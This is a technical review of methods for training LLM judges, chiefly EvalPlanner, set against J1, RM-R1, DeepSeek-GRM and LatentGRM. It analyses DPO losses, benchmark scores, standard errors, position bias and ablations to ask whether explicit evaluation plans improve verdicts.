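This advantage is small, however. If five plans for one instruction had success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, a correct trace picked at random would come from the best plan about 26% of the time and from the worst about 14%, compared with 20% each if success made no difference. The selected plan's success rate would average about 73%, compared with 70% across all five plans.

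Even this small advantage is uncertain. Saha and colleagues describe the SFT examples as a subset of the chosen traces in the DPO data. If this is literally true, a plan would be excluded whenever all four executions in an order succeed, because it would yield no preference pairs. The average number of usable traces per order would then be 4*p* − 4*p*⁴, which is the average number of correct executions minus those lost when all four are correct. This is 1.75 for a plan that succeeds half the time but only 0.98 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, so SFT would select the less reliable plan more often.

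DPO can also change plans indirectly because the model uses the same weights to write plans and to execute them. An update that makes the judge better at checking algebra during execution might also help it write a correct worked solution in its next plan, but the loss doesn't ensure this, and an update could make plans worse. Choosing which saved copy of the model to keep also influences plans indirectly, because Saha and colleagues are more likely to keep a copy whose better plans lead to more accurate verdicts on the held-out pairs.

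DPO directly rewards reaching the correct verdict from a given plan. If the plan is sound, this should usually favour executions that apply it carefully, but a faulty plan can reverse the incentive. Suppose the plan for a mathematics problem contains a wrong reference answer. One execution follows the plan and rejects the correct solution, while another notices the mistake and accepts the solution. The second becomes the chosen response in the training pair even though it departs from the plan. Training on such pairs should make verdicts more accurate, but it also teaches the judge that it need not base its verdict on its plan.

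The loss also depends only on the gap between the two traces, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. Fodeh and colleagues observe a related problem in their structured records, where DPO can improve the overall comparison while making some correct tokens less likely. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge has become more likely to write the correct executions in its training data.

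### The paper's description and the missing code

Saha and colleagues describe the effect of DPO differently, writing that it teaches the model to contrast correct and incorrect traces "that vary in both the plan and the execution", and that building pairs for every plan enables the model to write better plans. They also present the method as optimising plans and executions in the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. But when explaining the formula, they describe chosen and rejected traces that differ in their executions, which agrees with the formula.

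These statements are compatible if the first means only that plans vary across the data set. But under DPO, that variation doesn't directly train the model to prefer one plan over another, because both sides of each preference pair use the same plan.

Alternatively, the training code may also pair traces with different plans, which the published formula leaves out. The plan terms would then not cancel, and DPO would tend to favour the better plan. For example, two plans might have success rates of 90% and 50%, each with four executions in the same order. Pairing the better plan's correct executions with the worse plan's incorrect ones gives 4 × 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 7.2 preference pairs on average. Pairing the worse plan's correct executions with the better plan's incorrect ones gives 4 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the better plan would be on the chosen side nine times as often.

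The training code would settle the question, but Saha and colleagues announce no code release in the paper, and none appears to be public. The total number of preference pairs would also help. If five plans each succeed half the time, the published formula gives an average of 15 preference pairs per order, while pairing every correct trace with every incorrect one would give an average of 95. The figure of 22,000 in the results counts pairs of answers, each of which can produce many pairs of traces.

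Outcome-only training can still give plans a direct gradient. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues sample several complete outputs for the same prompt and compare each output's reward with the group's average. The outputs can begin with different criteria or reference answers. When an output earns an above-average reward, training makes all of its text more probable, including the criteria at the start. Over many samples, this favours criteria that tend to lead to correct verdicts. A verdict that is correct by luck can still reinforce bad criteria, and some later methods reward the plan itself.

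## Benchmark comparisons with other judge models

Saha and colleagues trained two EvalPlanner judges, one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, by rewarding correct verdicts. Both seed models could already judge fairly well, so the improvement from training is the difference between each judge's benchmark score and its seed model's score. The figures below are from Saha and colleagues (2025), except the PPE row, which comes from Whitehouse and colleagues.

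| Test set | Llama-3.1 seed | EvalPlanner | Llama-3.3 seed | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| PPE | – | – | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

EvalPlanner's 93.9 on RewardBench was the best published score for a judge that writes out its reasoning. Both seed models made large gains on RewardBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval. Gains on JudgeBench were less consistent. The same recipe added 8.0 points to the newer seed model's score but 0.6 to the older one's, and 0.6 points is only two pairs out of 350.

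### Where the large judge improved

EvalPlanner's gain on PPE comes entirely from the Correctness part, where a program can check the answers. With Llama-3.3 as the seed model, accuracy on that part rose from 65.7% to 70.2%, while accuracy on the Preference part, which is based on people's votes, fell from 65.9% to 65.6%. Within Correctness, the largest rise was on competition mathematics, from 73.1% to 81.7%. Those questions come from MATH, which also supplied about a fifth of EvalPlanner's training pairs. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on general knowledge questions, but by less than 3 points on coding and instruction following.

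The flat PPE Preference score is weak evidence against EvalPlanner in particular. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored only 68.0% on this subset, so the subset hardly separates strong judges from ordinary ones. Still, EvalPlanner's training did not make the judge better at predicting which responses people prefer.

Much of EvalPlanner's improvement on RM-Bench came from pairs in which the wrong answer was better presented. These pairs make up the benchmark's hard level, while in the easy level the correct answer is better presented. EvalPlanner scored 84.3% on hard pairs, 19.5 points above the Llama-3.3 seed model's 64.8%, and 81.1% on easy pairs, 3.6 points above the seed's 77.5%. The training data may explain the larger gain on hard pairs, since polish was a poor predictor of the label in the WildChat pairs.

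Saha and colleagues describe their RM-Bench figures as position-consistent accuracy in the January 2025 version of their paper and as single-order accuracy in the July version, but the figures are identical in both. The July description is probably right, because Whitehouse and colleagues reprint the same 82.1 as single-order accuracy. The gain over the seed model holds under either description, because both models' scores use the same metric.

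### The 8B judge became steadier without becoming more accurate

A smaller EvalPlanner judge that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on three benchmarks and declined on two. Its score rose from 69.5% to 83.0% on RewardBench, by 14 points on RM-Bench, and by 15 points on FollowBenchEval. Its score fell by about 2 points on JudgeBench, and Whitehouse and colleagues found that it fell from 55.5% to 54.1% on PPE.

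One possible reason is that RewardBench resembles the training data. Lambert and colleagues took most of its harder chat pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which many of the worse answers respond to a similar but different instruction. Wang and colleagues made the WildChat training pairs in the same way. In the 70B results, which Saha and colleagues break down by RewardBench's four categories, scores rose most on the harder chat pairs, from 70.2% to 89.4% with the Llama-3.1 seed. A judge could learn to spot answers to the wrong question without getting better at spotting the errors in PPE Correctness, which models made while trying to answer the right question.

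The 8B judge did become more consistent on PPE Correctness, where the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places fell from 44.1% to 25.7%. Its single-order accuracy fell slightly, from 54.7% to 53.0% in one order and from 54.1% to 52.4% in the other, but its position-consistent accuracy rose from 30.2% to 37.3%.

The share of pairs that the judge got right in at least one order is the sum of the two single-order accuracies minus position-consistent accuracy, because the sum counts pairs judged correctly in both orders twice.

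| PPE Correctness, share of pairs | Llama-3.1-8B seed | EvalPlanner 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Right in one order only | 48.4% | 30.8% |
| Right in neither order | 21.4% | 31.9% |

The judge's verdicts became much more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped, but of the pairs it had judged correctly in only one order, more became wrong in both orders than right in both. This is an improvement for a developer who wants the same answer every time, but it may not be for one who uses the verdicts as training rewards, because a model can learn a consistent error more easily than a random one.

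The same judge's consistency looks worse on JudgeBench. The seed model scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, while EvalPlanner scored 38.2% and 62.8%. The gap is almost as wide after training but in the opposite direction, so training seems to have reversed the position bias on these pairs. The share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped fell only from 37.4% to 30.5%.

This also affects how to interpret the large judge's scores on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, because steadier verdicts alone can raise position-consistent accuracy. With the Llama-3.3 seed, scores improved by 13.2 points on FollowBenchEval but by only 2.0 on the instruction-following pairs in PPE Correctness, which also test explicit constraints but are judged in a single order. Steadier verdicts could explain a good part of that difference, although the two sets differ in more than their metric.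 Whitehouse and colleagues report EvalPlanner's flip rates only for the 8B judge, so the size of the effect at 70B is unknown.

### Skywork-Critic and the choice of seed

Saha and colleagues' headline comparisons are with Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, one of the strongest judges on RewardBench at the time. They report that EvalPlanner leads by 13 points on FollowBenchEval and by up to 8 on RM-Bench, and performs comparably on JudgeBench. All three results are for the EvalPlanner judge trained from Llama-3.3, whereas Skywork-Critic was trained from the older Llama-3.1. The paper's tables also include an EvalPlanner judge trained from Llama-3.1, which would be a fairer comparison.

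| Test set | Skywork-Critic (Llama-3.1) | EvalPlanner (Llama-3.1) | Same-seed difference | Difference with the Llama-3.3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.3 | 93.9 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 74.1 | 80.0 | +5.9 | +8.0 |
| JudgeBench | 57.1 | 50.9 | −6.2 | −0.5 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 56.6 | +4.4 | +13.2 |

On FollowBenchEval, two thirds of EvalPlanner's headline lead disappears. Llama-3.3 scored 52.2% without additional training, the same as Skywork-Critic, so a developer could have matched Skywork-Critic on this test just by switching to the newer Llama.

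Of the four same-seed differences, only the one on RM-Bench is clearly larger than chance would explain. The lead on RewardBench is about one standard error. On JudgeBench, each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 6.2-point deficit is at most weak evidence against EvalPlanner. It is certainly not evidence in its favor, though, and JudgeBench is the benchmark whose pairs most need careful checking.

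EvalPlanner reached these scores with about 22,000 answer pairs and no human labels. Skywork-Critic used 80,000 pairs, and SFR-Judge, another judge from the same Llama-3.1 seed, used 680,000 and scored 92.7% on RewardBench. EvalPlanner's approach is an advantage where labelled pairs are scarce, but it reduces computation less than it reduces data, because Saha and colleagues sampled 40 evaluations of every pair.

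### FollowBenchEval and its sampling error

EvalPlanner has its largest lead on FollowBenchEval, a benchmark whose designers also designed EvalPlanner. They intended the benchmark to test whether a judge can plan for several constraints and then check them all. The constraints cover content, situation, style, format and worked examples. A typical one is to write a summary within 20 words.

For each instruction, Saha and colleagues sampled the passing and the failing answer from the same small model (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B or Mistral-7B). This keeps their style similar, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the better writer. The correct verdict should depend much less on taste than it does in ordinary chat. But Saha and colleagues don't explain how they established which answers met every constraint, and a style constraint can be hard to check with certainty.

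The set has only 205 pairs. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.5 percentage points here for scores near 50%. A 95% interval therefore extends roughly 7 points on either side of each score.

When two judges are tested on the same pairs, the significance of the gap between them depends on the pairs that only one of them gets right. EvalPlanner's 4.4-point lead over Skywork-Critic, which was trained from the same seed model, amounts to 9 pairs. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if just one judge was right on about 20 pairs or fewer, for example 14 against 5. Two judges that each miss almost half of the set probably differ on many more pairs than that, so the lead is probably not significant. The 13.2-point gain over the Llama-3.3 seed amounts to 27 pairs and is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

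EvalPlanner's accuracy gains show no sign of growing with the number of constraints in an instruction, even on the set built to show the benefit of planning. They should grow if listing the constraints in a plan is what helps. With the Llama-3.3 seed, accuracy rose by 17.0 points on instructions with one constraint and by 12.1 on those with five, and with the Llama-3.1 seed by 14.9 and 6.1. Against Skywork-Critic on the same seed, EvalPlanner was three pairs ahead at four constraints and level at five. Judging from the percentages, there were between 33 and 47 pairs at each level, so random variation could easily hide a modest trend.

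### Why finished judges cannot isolate planning

Even when EvalPlanner and Skywork-Critic start from the same seed model, they differ in their training pairs, how those pairs were labeled, the training method, and what the judge writes before its verdict. Saha and colleagues describe the baselines on FollowBenchEval as judges that do not explicitly plan or reason. EvalPlanner could beat such a judge because of its plan or its reasoning, and could lose to one because of the training data.

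Comparing EvalPlanner with its seed model removes only one of these differences. The trained judge was also trained on thousands of labelled comparisons, with the answers in both orders, and learned to write longer evaluations. All of these could raise its score even without a plan.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested EvalPlanner alongside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had no special training as a judge. That model began from the same Llama-3.3 model as EvalPlanner and was trained on 800,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated. The comparison gives some idea of how much general reasoning could contribute to judging.

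| Test set | Llama-3.3 seed | R1-distilled Llama | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.8 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 48.6 | 46.0 | 56.6 |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 |

General reasoning training gave the distilled model all of EvalPlanner's gain on PPE Correctness and most of it on RM-Bench, but little of it on RewardBench and almost none on the two sets that require the right verdict in both orders. Training on comparisons in both orders, or on pairs that resemble the test, should help most on these last three benchmarks. The results fit the hypothesis that extra reasoning helps as much as planning does and that ordinary judge training accounts for the rest of EvalPlanner's gain. They don't prove it, because the distilled model differs from EvalPlanner in many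 other ways and may have written plans of its own.

Scores from separate papers are even harder to compare. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B scores 48.6% on JudgeBench in Saha and colleagues' table and 63.1% in *JudgePanel* (2026), where the main results don't require the judge to be right in both orders of the two responses. That difference is larger than any of EvalPlanner's gains on JudgeBench.

### Judges in late 2026

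Newer judges have outscored EvalPlanner on most of these benchmarks. One of the strongest, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, is a reward model that reads one answer at a time and outputs a number without writing any reasoning. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) measured its accuracy at 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. Because the model scores each answer separately, swapping the order changed only 0.2% of its decisions across the benchmarks, so its position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench must also be close to 76.4%. EvalPlanner's best position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 56.6%, with a model almost nine times the size.

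Nandakishore also tested Qwen3-8B, a language model of the same size, which had to answer almost immediately, without reasoning first. It scored 77.8% on RewardBench and 61.1% on JudgeBench, and 21.9% of its decisions flipped. The reward model's lead therefore does not come from written reasoning. A reward model also gives users no explanation of its score to inspect, and EvalPlanner was supposed to improve such explanations as well as accuracy.

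RewardBench has saturated, meaning that the best systems now score so close to 100% that the remaining differences between them are not very informative. A judge that scores 97.6% disagrees with the labels on only about 70 of nearly 3,000 pairs, and some of the labels may be wrong. Small judges that write out their reasoning still have room to improve. The 8B judge trained in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached 87.2%.

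RM-Bench is close to saturation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 90.8% for a 26B judge that compares answers in pairs, with 94.1% on the easy level and 86.4% on the hard level. The paper also notes that pairwise scores on RM-Bench are not directly comparable with scores from reward models that rate one answer at a time. The same judge scored 88.3% on a subset of JudgeBench.

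JudgeBench still separates strong judges from cheaper ones. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They focused on JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 on ordinary preference pairs, at less than a hundredth of the price. It trailed GPT-6 by 12 points on JudgeBench and by 14 on 570 further pairs from PPE and another part of JudgeBench. Neither judge gave a written explanation in these tests, but GPT-6 could reason internally before answering.

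Faulty labels don't explain the gap. When human reviewers examined 69 disputed JudgeBench items without knowing which judge had given which verdict, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. Li and colleagues conclude that a cheap judge is enough when the verdict is apparent from the text, but falls behind when the judge must derive the answer, as in mathematics, code and logic. EvalPlanner showed the same pattern on PPE, with gains on checkable answers and none on preferences.

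In most tasks in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, the judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing yields 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 87.6%, but Nandakishore had selected it because it led the benchmark's leaderboard among open models of its size. In a databank of test results, Stanford AIMS Lab lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated after 188 systems, and it gives JudgeBench the same status.

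Other new benchmarks test material that older ones omit. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* uses answers that combine text and images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, scored 66% to 75% on it, while people score above 90%. *RankJudge* (2026) has judges compare whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on it than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it reasoned too little before giving its verdict, and none of the revised prompts closed the gap. Li and colleagues found that every language-model judge they tested performed near chance on long prose without a reference text, yet was still confident.

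*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) gives more direct evidence about planning because it holds the model fixed. Giving GPT-5.4 task-specific criteria, a simple form of evaluation plan, added 3.0 points at almost no cost. Combining several scores for each answer added 9.8 points at five times the cost, and using both methods brought accuracy to 83.6%.

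## Training experiments that vary the plan and hold the data fixed

Finished judges differ in too many ways for their benchmark scores to show what planning contributes. Ablations give better evidence because they compare versions of one model trained on the same data, with a single component changed each time. Saha and colleagues ran several on EvalPlanner, and papers on later judges report others that test the plan more directly.

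### What each step of EvalPlanner's training adds

For these ablations, Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 MATH instructions and tested it on RewardBench.

| Judge | RewardBench | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 84.0 | – |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 | +2.2 |
| SFT on plan, execution and verdict | 86.8 | +0.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 90.5 | +3.7 |

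The verdict-only judge, trained on the labels alone, writes no reasoning, yet it beats the seed model, whose prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Adding a plan and an execution to the training examples raises the score by another 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. A RewardBench score is the average of four category scores, and the harder chat category has only 456 pairs, so each judge's overall score has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The standard error of the gap between two judges can be as large as 0.9 points.

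DPO accounts for more than half of the total improvement, and 3.7 points is far too large a gain to be sampling error. But the plan cancels out of the published DPO loss, so the step that produced the largest gain does not directly train the plan. The plan may still have contributed, because a judge with a good plan might learn more from DPO than a judge without one.

To test whether the plan is needed for accuracy, Saha and colleagues would have had to train one more judge with the same SFT and DPO but with free reasoning in place of a plan. If that judge also reached about 90.5%, the plan would be unnecessary for accuracy on this benchmark. They would also have had to keep the number of preference pairs equal, because without a shared plan to restrict which evaluations can be paired, free reasoning would yield several times as many pairs.

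Somewhat surprisingly for a judge that trained only on mathematics, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on safety and 9.6 on harder chat, as well as by 7.4 on the reasoning pairs. What the judge learned therefore also helped with requests that have no worked solution. It could have learned a habit of planning or, equally, a habit of checking both answers closely before choosing.

### The form of the plan and the number of samples

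Saha and colleagues also replaced the open planning prompt with two stricter ones, one for generating a list of criteria and the other for generating a list of verification questions.

| Type of plan | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| List of criteria | 83.9 |
| Verification questions | 84.8 |
| Unconstrained | 86.8 |

The judge with unconstrained plans scored the same as the SFT judge in the first table, so Saha and colleagues probably compared the three plan types before DPO. If so, both stricter types did worse than the verdict-only judge, which scored 86.2% without any reasoning. The judge with a list of criteria did no better than the untrained seed model. Scores varied by 2.9 points across the three plan types, while the best type beat the verdict-only judge by 0.6 points.

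This comparison changes more than the plan's structure, because the open prompt also invites a reference answer and tends to produce more detailed plans. A worked solution probably helps a judge trained on mathematics problems more than a criterion such as "the reasoning is clear" does. The advantage of unconstrained plans may therefore come from the reference answers some of them contain.

In a third ablation, Saha and colleagues varied how many plans and executions they sampled for each answer pair. The last column below is an estimate of the resulting number of preference pairs. It assumes that each plan succeeds 70% of the time and that half of the executions use each order of the answers.

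| Plans | Executions per plan | RewardBench | Preference pairs per answer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 88.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 89.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 90.5 | 25.2 |

Going from three plans to five added 0.5 points, which is within the sampling error. Doubling the executions added 1.2 points, but it also produced six times as many preference pairs, because the number of possible pairings grows much faster than the number of executions. More data of any kind might have produced the same gain. To test whether a variety of plans helps, a developer would have to change the number of plans while keeping the number of preference pairs constant.

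### J1: the same answer pairs with online reinforcement learning

J1 keeps EvalPlanner's 22,000 answer pairs but replaces SFT and DPO with online reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and uses no supplied example evaluations. Whitehouse and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled five evaluations for each prompt, and put both orders of every answer pair in the same training batch.

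The table compares the two 70B judges, both trained from Llama-3.3. The standard errors treat the pairs as independent and the two judges' mistakes as unrelated.

| Test set | EvalPlanner | J1 | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 67.9 | 69.6 | +1.7 | 0.4 |
| RewardBench | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| RM-Bench | 82.1 | 82.7 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 56.6 | 60.0 | +3.4 | 3.7 |
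| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 65.4 | 69.3 | +3.9 | 4.6 |

Only the lead on PPE is clearly larger than sampling error. J1 leads by 12 pairs on JudgeBench and by 8 on FollowBenchEval. EvalPlanner's small lead on RewardBench is also well within the error, though J1 had a slight advantage there because Whitehouse and colleagues chose their version of the model by its RewardBench accuracy. Saha and colleagues chose theirs using separate held-out pairs.

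The difference is much larger at 8B, where J1 beat EvalPlanner on all five test sets and on both parts of PPE, averaging 61.5% against 55.9% over these six measures. A judge can therefore match or beat EvalPlanner without a separate planning stage. But J1 also learned from its own fresh evaluations and could write up to 4,096 tokens, twice EvalPlanner's limit, so the result doesn't show that planning is useless.

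J1's default prompt contains instructions for the model to include its criteria for a high-quality response, a detailed comparison of the two answers and, "when helpful, a reference answer". Training may have strengthened the judges' habit of outlining criteria and writing reference answers, but they did not discover this kind of planning by themselves.

### A free prompt against a planning prompt

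Whitehouse and colleagues also ran the most direct test of EvalPlanner's structure. They trained a second 8B judge with the same seed model, answer pairs, algorithm and reward, but replaced the default prompt, which calls for one continuous piece of thinking, with one modelled on EvalPlanner's. The new prompt contains instructions to write a plan between one pair of markers, carry it out between another, and stick to it.

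| Measure | Free thinking | Plan and execution | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 59.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 58.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.8 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 71.8 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 42.0 | 44.3 | +2.3 | 3.7 |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 48.3 | 50.2 | +1.9 | 4.9 |
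| Mean | 61.5 | 61.7 | +0.2 | 1.1 |

None of the six gaps reaches two standard errors. The planning judge did slightly worse on the large single-order sets and slightly better on the two small sets that require the right verdict in both orders. If that pattern were real, it would suggest that planning makes a judge more consistent across orders rather than more accurate, but the gains on the small sets are only 8 and 4 pairs. The 95% interval for the mean runs from about −2 to +2 points, which rules out a large average effect but not a modest one.

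These errors account only for the choice of test pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues report one training run for each prompt, and a second run could give different results. In another ablation, they subtracted a point for wrong verdicts instead of giving zero, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. This minor change to the reward moved the scores more than the change of prompt did.

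Other choices mattered far more. The planning version of J1 and the 8B EvalPlanner both write a plan, carry it out and give a verdict, and both were trained on the same answer pairs, but their mean scores differ by almost six points. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge that scores each answer separately. On JudgeBench, it scored the correct answer higher in 57.7% of pairs, while the default pairwise judge chose the correct answer in both presentation orders in 42.0%.

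The free prompt also involved planning, since both judges had to state criteria and could write a reference answer. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to do this in a separate stage before the checking, and at this scale there was no sign that it does. It can't show how a judge that wrote no criteria would perform. Both prompts also showed the two answers before the judge wrote anything, so neither plan was independent of them.

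### Removing rubrics and principles

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to removing the plan altogether. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with online reinforcement learning under three prompts. The simplest has the judge compare the answers, give its evaluation and name the better one. The second has it first write a rubric for the question, with a weight for each criterion and a justification. The third has it classify the task as chat or reasoning, then write a rubric if it is chat, or solve the problem itself and check the answers against its solution if it is reasoning.

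Before reinforcement learning, the full RM-R1 recipe trains the judge to imitate about 8,700 evaluations by two stronger models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

| Judge | RewardBench | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 85.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, free reasoning | 89.5 | +3.7 |
| With self-written rubrics | 90.1 | +0.6 |
| With task sorting as well | 90.8 | +0.7 |
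| With imitation of stronger models first | 91.4 | +0.6 |

The judge in the second row trains on correct and incorrect evaluations but writes no plan, a condition that EvalPlanner's ablations lack. It achieves two thirds of the total improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Every later step did add something, but each added less than one standard error of the difference. Rubrics and task sorting together added 1.3 points, which at most suggests that they help.

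Within these totals, the gain on reasoning pairs is probably real. When Chen and colleagues added task sorting, accuracy on these pairs rose from 94.2% to 96.3%, while the other three categories changed by less than a point. On reasoning pairs, the new prompt replaces the rubric with a worked solution, so a plan may help most when it contains something definite to check against.

A rubric's emphasis can also decide the verdict. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation step gave relevance 40% of the weight and comprehensiveness and clarity 30% each, then chose the longer list of symptoms. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer, which the benchmark marks as better. Both judges wrote a rubric, so the difference lay in its content and in how they applied it. Even with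 the better rubric, the RM-R1 judge wrongly counted vision loss, a recognised complication of the disease, as an error.

RewardBench may be a poor test of whether a plan helps, though. Chen and colleagues also trained the same model to give only a verdict, using all of their roughly 72,000 answer pairs. The table compares this verdict-only model with the full RM-R1 judge on three benchmarks, including RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

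| Test set | Verdict only | RM-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 | +0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 | +3.7 |
| RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 | +7.1 |

With this much training data, judges that reason and judges that don't score nearly the same on RewardBench, but their scores differ on the other two benchmarks. The ablations of EvalPlanner's plans and RM-R1's rubrics used only RewardBench, so a small effect in those ablations could be larger on other benchmarks. J1's test on six measures therefore deserves more weight.

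Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning, training a 14B judge with limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens and applying the same limit in testing. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose with the limit. This supports the rival hypothesis that extra reasoning helps regardless of its structure, although a higher limit also leaves room for a longer rubric or solution.

The strongest evidence for explicit criteria comes from DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Gemma-2-27B. It writes criteria for each question, called "principles", then critiques each answer, and finally scores each from 1 to 10. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its average over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. Removing the principles lowered this average from 69.9% to 67.5%, and from 70.6% to 68.0% when the researchers sampled eight evaluations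 and added up the scores. The benchmarks contain tens of thousands of test pairs, so sampling error cannot explain either drop.

The drop is a fair measure of planning's effect if the judge without principles trained without them from the start. If it learned to write principles and then had to judge without them, the unfamiliar format could explain part of the loss. Liu and colleagues also trained a more conventional judge on the same Gemma model with all the compatible data, and it averaged 67.8%, close to the 67.5% of the judge without principles. This makes the unfamiliar format a less likely explanation, although they suspect that the conventional judge scored lower because it had no practice in rating single answers.

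One plausible reason principles matter more here than in J1 or RM-R1 is that a judge scoring each answer needs some idea of what a 6 or an 8 means, which written criteria can provide. A judge that only picks the better of two answers can compare them directly. In J1, the judge with the free prompt was also already writing criteria.

The quality of the principles also matters. In a preliminary experiment without training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles, and its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only the principles that had led to the correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. A judge can't apply this filter in practice, because it requires knowing the right verdict. Online reinforcement learning also favours principles that lead to correct verdicts, which could explain why principles helped the trained judge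 when GPT-4o's own principles did not help GPT-4o.

### Does the judge need to write out its checks?

All of these judges write their checks in words. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether writing them out is necessary. Its judge, LatentGRM, reads a rubric, the instruction and both answers, then computes a series of vectors (lists of numbers) and outputs only the verdict. At each step, an ordinary language model picks one token and reads it back in, whereas LatentGRM reads back a weighted blend of its ten most probable tokens, which can carry more information than any one of them.

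To train the judge, Yuan and colleagues compressed 35,612 written evaluations into vectors, with one vector for about every eight tokens. The judge learned to produce such vectors itself before giving its verdict. For comparison, they trained a judge called Rubric-RM on the original text of the same evaluations. Both judges started from the same Qwen3 models and received the same rubrics.

Compression did not reduce average accuracy. With a majority vote over five evaluations, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight test sets at 8B and 67.8% at 4B, compared with 68.1% and 67.0% for the written judge. The advantage comes entirely from the Focus part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge recognises good answers that stay on topic. Without it, both 8B judges average 66.3%. LatentGRM took about a ninth as many steps and ran six to seven times faster.

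Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge that reads the same rubric and gives its verdict immediately. The table gives results for all three 8B judges on the four sets where this comparison is available. Precise IF, another part of RewardBench 2, tests whether answers follow exact instructions.

| Judge | Votes | Chat | Chat Hard | Precise IF | Focus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 90.9 | 67.2 | 35.9 | 85.2 | 69.8 |
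| Written checks | 1 | 89.8 | 69.8 | 31.9 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| Latent checks | 1 | 88.7 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| Verdict only | 5 | 91.6 | 67.4 | 41.6 | 86.6 | 71.8 |
| Written checks | 5 | 91.8 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| Latent checks | 5 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 43.4 | 87.5 | 73.5 |

With a single evaluation, the judge that wrote out its checks had the lowest mean of the three. It beat the verdict-only judge only on the harder chat pairs, by 2.6 points, and scored more than 7 points lower on Focus. With five votes, the two were level. So writing out the execution does not reliably improve the verdicts of a judge that already has a rubric, at least for small models on test sets made up mainly of chat and instruction following. The result might differ for mathematics and code, where the judge often has to work something out in several steps.

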